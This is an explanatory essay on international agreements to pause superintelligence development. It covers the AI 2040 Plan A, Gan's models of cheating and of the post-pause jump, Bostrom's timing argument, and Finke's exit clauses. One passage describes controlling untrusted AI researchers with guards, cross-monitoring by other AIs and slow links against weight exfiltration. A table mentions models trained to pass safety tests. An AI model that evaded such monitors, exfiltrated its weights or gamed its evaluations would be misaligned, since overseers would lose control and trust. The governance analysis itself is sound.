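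Scher and colleagues suggest lifting MIRI's proposed halt only after alignment researchers have a "years-long track record" of solving problems. A delay of one or two years could not meet that condition, however well the research went.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for a limited delay, on 9 July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and his five co-authors want to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

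| Date in the scenario | What the United States and China do |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Agree to avoid a race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | Train better models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both raise together |
| 2035 | Pause at the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Resume development |

*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a plan with two pauses. In the first, the whole world stops all new training runs for a time to set up inspections before the controlled training begins. The later pause is for solving alignment.

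During the later pause, vast numbers of AI systems would do alignment research. People would not have to trust them fully, since guards would search everyone entering or leaving the data centres and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Astral Codex Ten concedes that these precautions would not contain a true superintelligence, which is why the pause would come before one exists.

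The delay would hardly feel like a pause to most people. The economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

Plan A's supporters oppose waiting much longer because they expect any agreement to weaken. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China might also hide about 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous military AI, and the AI Futures Project estimates that building it would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, someone might eventually train a dangerous model on equipment a university could afford.

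Scher and colleagues want a longer halt but share some of these worries. They accept that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### How an agreement can weaken while everyone obeys it

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses Plan A as an example to ask how long such a pause could last. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding computing power. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but with each year of the pause, a follower that cheats can close it faster.

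The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's ideas. Once the leader stops, copying helps less and less, because there is less left to copy. If *G* is the gap, *a* the follower's own progress per month and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying, the time it needs to catch up is

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ*.

As an illustration, let the gap be 40 units and *δ* be 10%. Suppose that growing computing power doubles the follower's own research speed every year, and ignore any growth after it starts to cheat:

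| When the follower starts to cheat | Its own research, units a month | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 1 | 16.1 |
| After one year | 2 | 11.0 |
| After two years | 4 | 6.9 |
| After three years | 8 | 4.1 |

In Gan's fuller calculation, the time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own development falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

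Gan then works out what it costs to deter the follower, using invented payoffs:

1. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, they race and it gets 1.0.
2. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating pays 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Complying is at least as good when *p* is about 32% or more.
3. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have fewer months to find the secret project. They need more intensive monitoring to keep the chance at 32%.
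4. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is all it gains by complying instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but neither would think it worth the price.

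The result changes a lot with the assumptions. The agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. It lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which also rules out an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

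Gan also tries the AI Futures Project's guess of a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed. At first, the leader would then rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so the follower has no reason to fear detection. Safety research makes the threat to restart the race believable after about six months, but monitoring becomes too expensive about four months later. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. The result depends so much on the assumed danger that 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last.

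Being overtaken may also matter less than Gan's payoffs suggest. In the same model, a leader that let its rival cheat throughout a three-year pause would still be the first to build AI better than human experts in every scientific field, because it has far more computing power. The follower would gain a decisive advantage only if it could use its temporary lead, for example to attack.

The time limit also depends on the secret project getting more computing power each year. Under Plan A, inspectors would send all new chips to monitored sites, so a project using hidden chips would have to rely mainly on better algorithms. This partly explains why the AI Futures Project expects such a project to need over a decade. The project would also have much further to go than Gan's follower, which only has to match the frozen frontier.

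Countries could lengthen the delay further by dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that anyone who cheated might then need ten years or more to rebuild. They left this measure out of their draft because they wanted people to keep using existing AI.

### The jump when a pause ends

Growing computing power can also be a problem even if nobody cheats, because developers can use all the hardware they have accumulated at once when the pause ends. AI may then advance much faster than it would have without the pause.

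Gan's model shows how large this effect could be. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up by the square root of the increase. After three years, developers would have 64 times as much computing power and could do research eight times as fast. The table starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and follows it until AI surpasses human scientists in every field:

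| Length of the joint pause | Time to finish after restarting | Delay gained overall | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None | 80% |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 2.3% |

A one-year pause delays the result by only about five months. But in the model it still greatly reduces the danger, because safety research continues and each year of that research cuts the later risk by almost two-thirds. The main reply to the worry about a jump is that a short pause can be worthwhile if people learn enough during it.

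These percentages don't show how long a real pause should last, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match a guess by the AI Futures Project that a system of safety reviews would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The low figures also hold only if the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes. If the other country carries on with weaker safety practices, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%.

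The model also treats each step in capability as equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year, so it leaves out much of what people fear about a jump. A government that had to understand new models, test them and write rules might cope much worse if 18 months of progress arrived in under four.

Negotiators could soften the jump by lifting the limits gradually, as both Finke and Plan A propose, rather than in one day, as an ordinary sunset clause would. Suppose computing power has grown 64-fold during a pause. If the permitted amount then doubled every three months while the supply kept doubling every six, developers would have to wait another three years before they could use all their computing power.

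Governments could also restrict new data centres during the pause, so that less hardware piled up. Even without such a rule, companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. But if they knew when training could resume, they would have good reason to keep buying chips so they were ready by then.

### Pausing early or late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today and models the tradeoff between the safety gained by waiting and the lives that superintelligence might have saved or improved. He concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence, then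 pause briefly before deploying it fully.

A rough calculation shows why such a pause would be limited in length. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, another year of waiting would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's model, the second year of a joint pause cuts the risk by about 20 points, the third by about 5 and the fourth by 0.8. Someone who accepted both sets of assumptions would stop after about four years. Counting future generations would justify waiting much longer, because a catastrophe would prevent them from existing.

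Researchers have good reasons to prefer a late pause, because they could study the systems they were worried about instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use those systems to help with the research. But governments could easily miss the chance for a late pause. In Gan's scenario, AI makes half of its progress in the last three months of an 18-month period, and those months account for three-quarters of the danger, so a government that took four months to declare a pause would be too late.

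A country that slows down alone near the end may also increase the worldwide risk. Gan tests a rule that lets researchers use only a model from some months earlier, which resembles Amodei's waiting period. The rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 87%, because a less careful rival catches up when the models are most dangerous. Gan finds that the best time for a single country to begin a full pause is at the start if progress takes 18 months, but nearly 15 months in if it takes 36.

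In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version complains that Bostrom's surgery analogy gives the patient no say in whether to have the surgery. The commenter also expects people to quote the paper as an argument for speed, although it covers only one moral view and recommends no particular policy.

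Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. His conclusion supports a short pause at the right moment much more than an 18-month moratorium that begins whenever Congress passes it.

### Ways to end an agreement

Countries can agree to limit AI for different reasons. Finke lists systems that escape human control, military AI that undermines deterrence, misuse such as engineered pandemics, and economic harm such as unemployment. A government worried mainly about pandemics might want to resume development once it had good defences against them, while its partner was still waiting for progress on alignment.

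Finke considers an agreement between NATO members and China that caps the computing power used for training. Finke judges possible ways to end it mainly by how accurately they track whether the danger has fallen. Governments would also want to know clearly when the agreement had ended, keep some freedom to leave, and use methods that have worked before.

| How the limits end or loosen | Accuracy, in Finke's view | What could go wrong |
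|---|---|---|
| No exit in the text | Medium | The limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | Developers can prepare for it, and lobbyists know when to press |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Others may dispute the reason, as they did when North Korea left the NPT |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Someone could cause an incident to keep the limits in place |
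| A joint global AI project | Medium | A country whose membership is required could block it |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Governments and experts may disagree about how much is enough |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not rated | Members may reject the conditions |

The absence of incidents is also weak evidence, because AI that is safe under the limits might not stay safe without them.

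Finke recommends combining several of these. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If the member states couldn't agree on conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

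The notice period could cause problems if it also applied to a country whose partner was cheating. In Gan's example, needing even two months to respond moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Negotiators could avoid this by allowing an immediate response to a proven violation.

A date, a condition and a checkpoint give different people the power to end a limit:

| What ends the limit | Who decides | What evidence counts | How people could game it |
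|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody, unless lawmakers or member states renew it | None | Developers stockpile chips and wait |
| A condition for the whole field | A legislature, member states or an expert council | Research results, expert agreement or a record of incidents | Companies meet the wording without solving the problem, or opponents of AI keep raising the standard |
| A checkpoint for one model | A regulator or outside evaluator | Tests and a written safety case | Developers train the model to pass the tests or look for a lenient evaluator |

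A date is harder to dispute than a condition or a checkpoint, because the other two require someone to judge the evidence. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* criticizes Plan A for relying on such judgment, since its inspectors could count chips reliably but someone would still have to decide whether a safety case was solid or "motivated reasoning dressed in mathematics".

A checkpoint at least lets the judges make a smaller decision. They can allow one model to proceed, watch what happens and tighten the rules for the next. An expert council that lifts a worldwide limit may not be able to restore it, particularly once countries have started to race. Raising the limit gradually, as Finke proposes, would give such a council some of the same protection.

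Finke's five-year deadline would pressure governments to agree on what counts as safe. But if they fail to agree, any country that wants to resume development can end the agreement by refusing to extend it. If the limits instead continued until everyone accepted the conditions for resuming, a country that never wanted to resume could block every proposal. Negotiators could require a large majority, though the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto.
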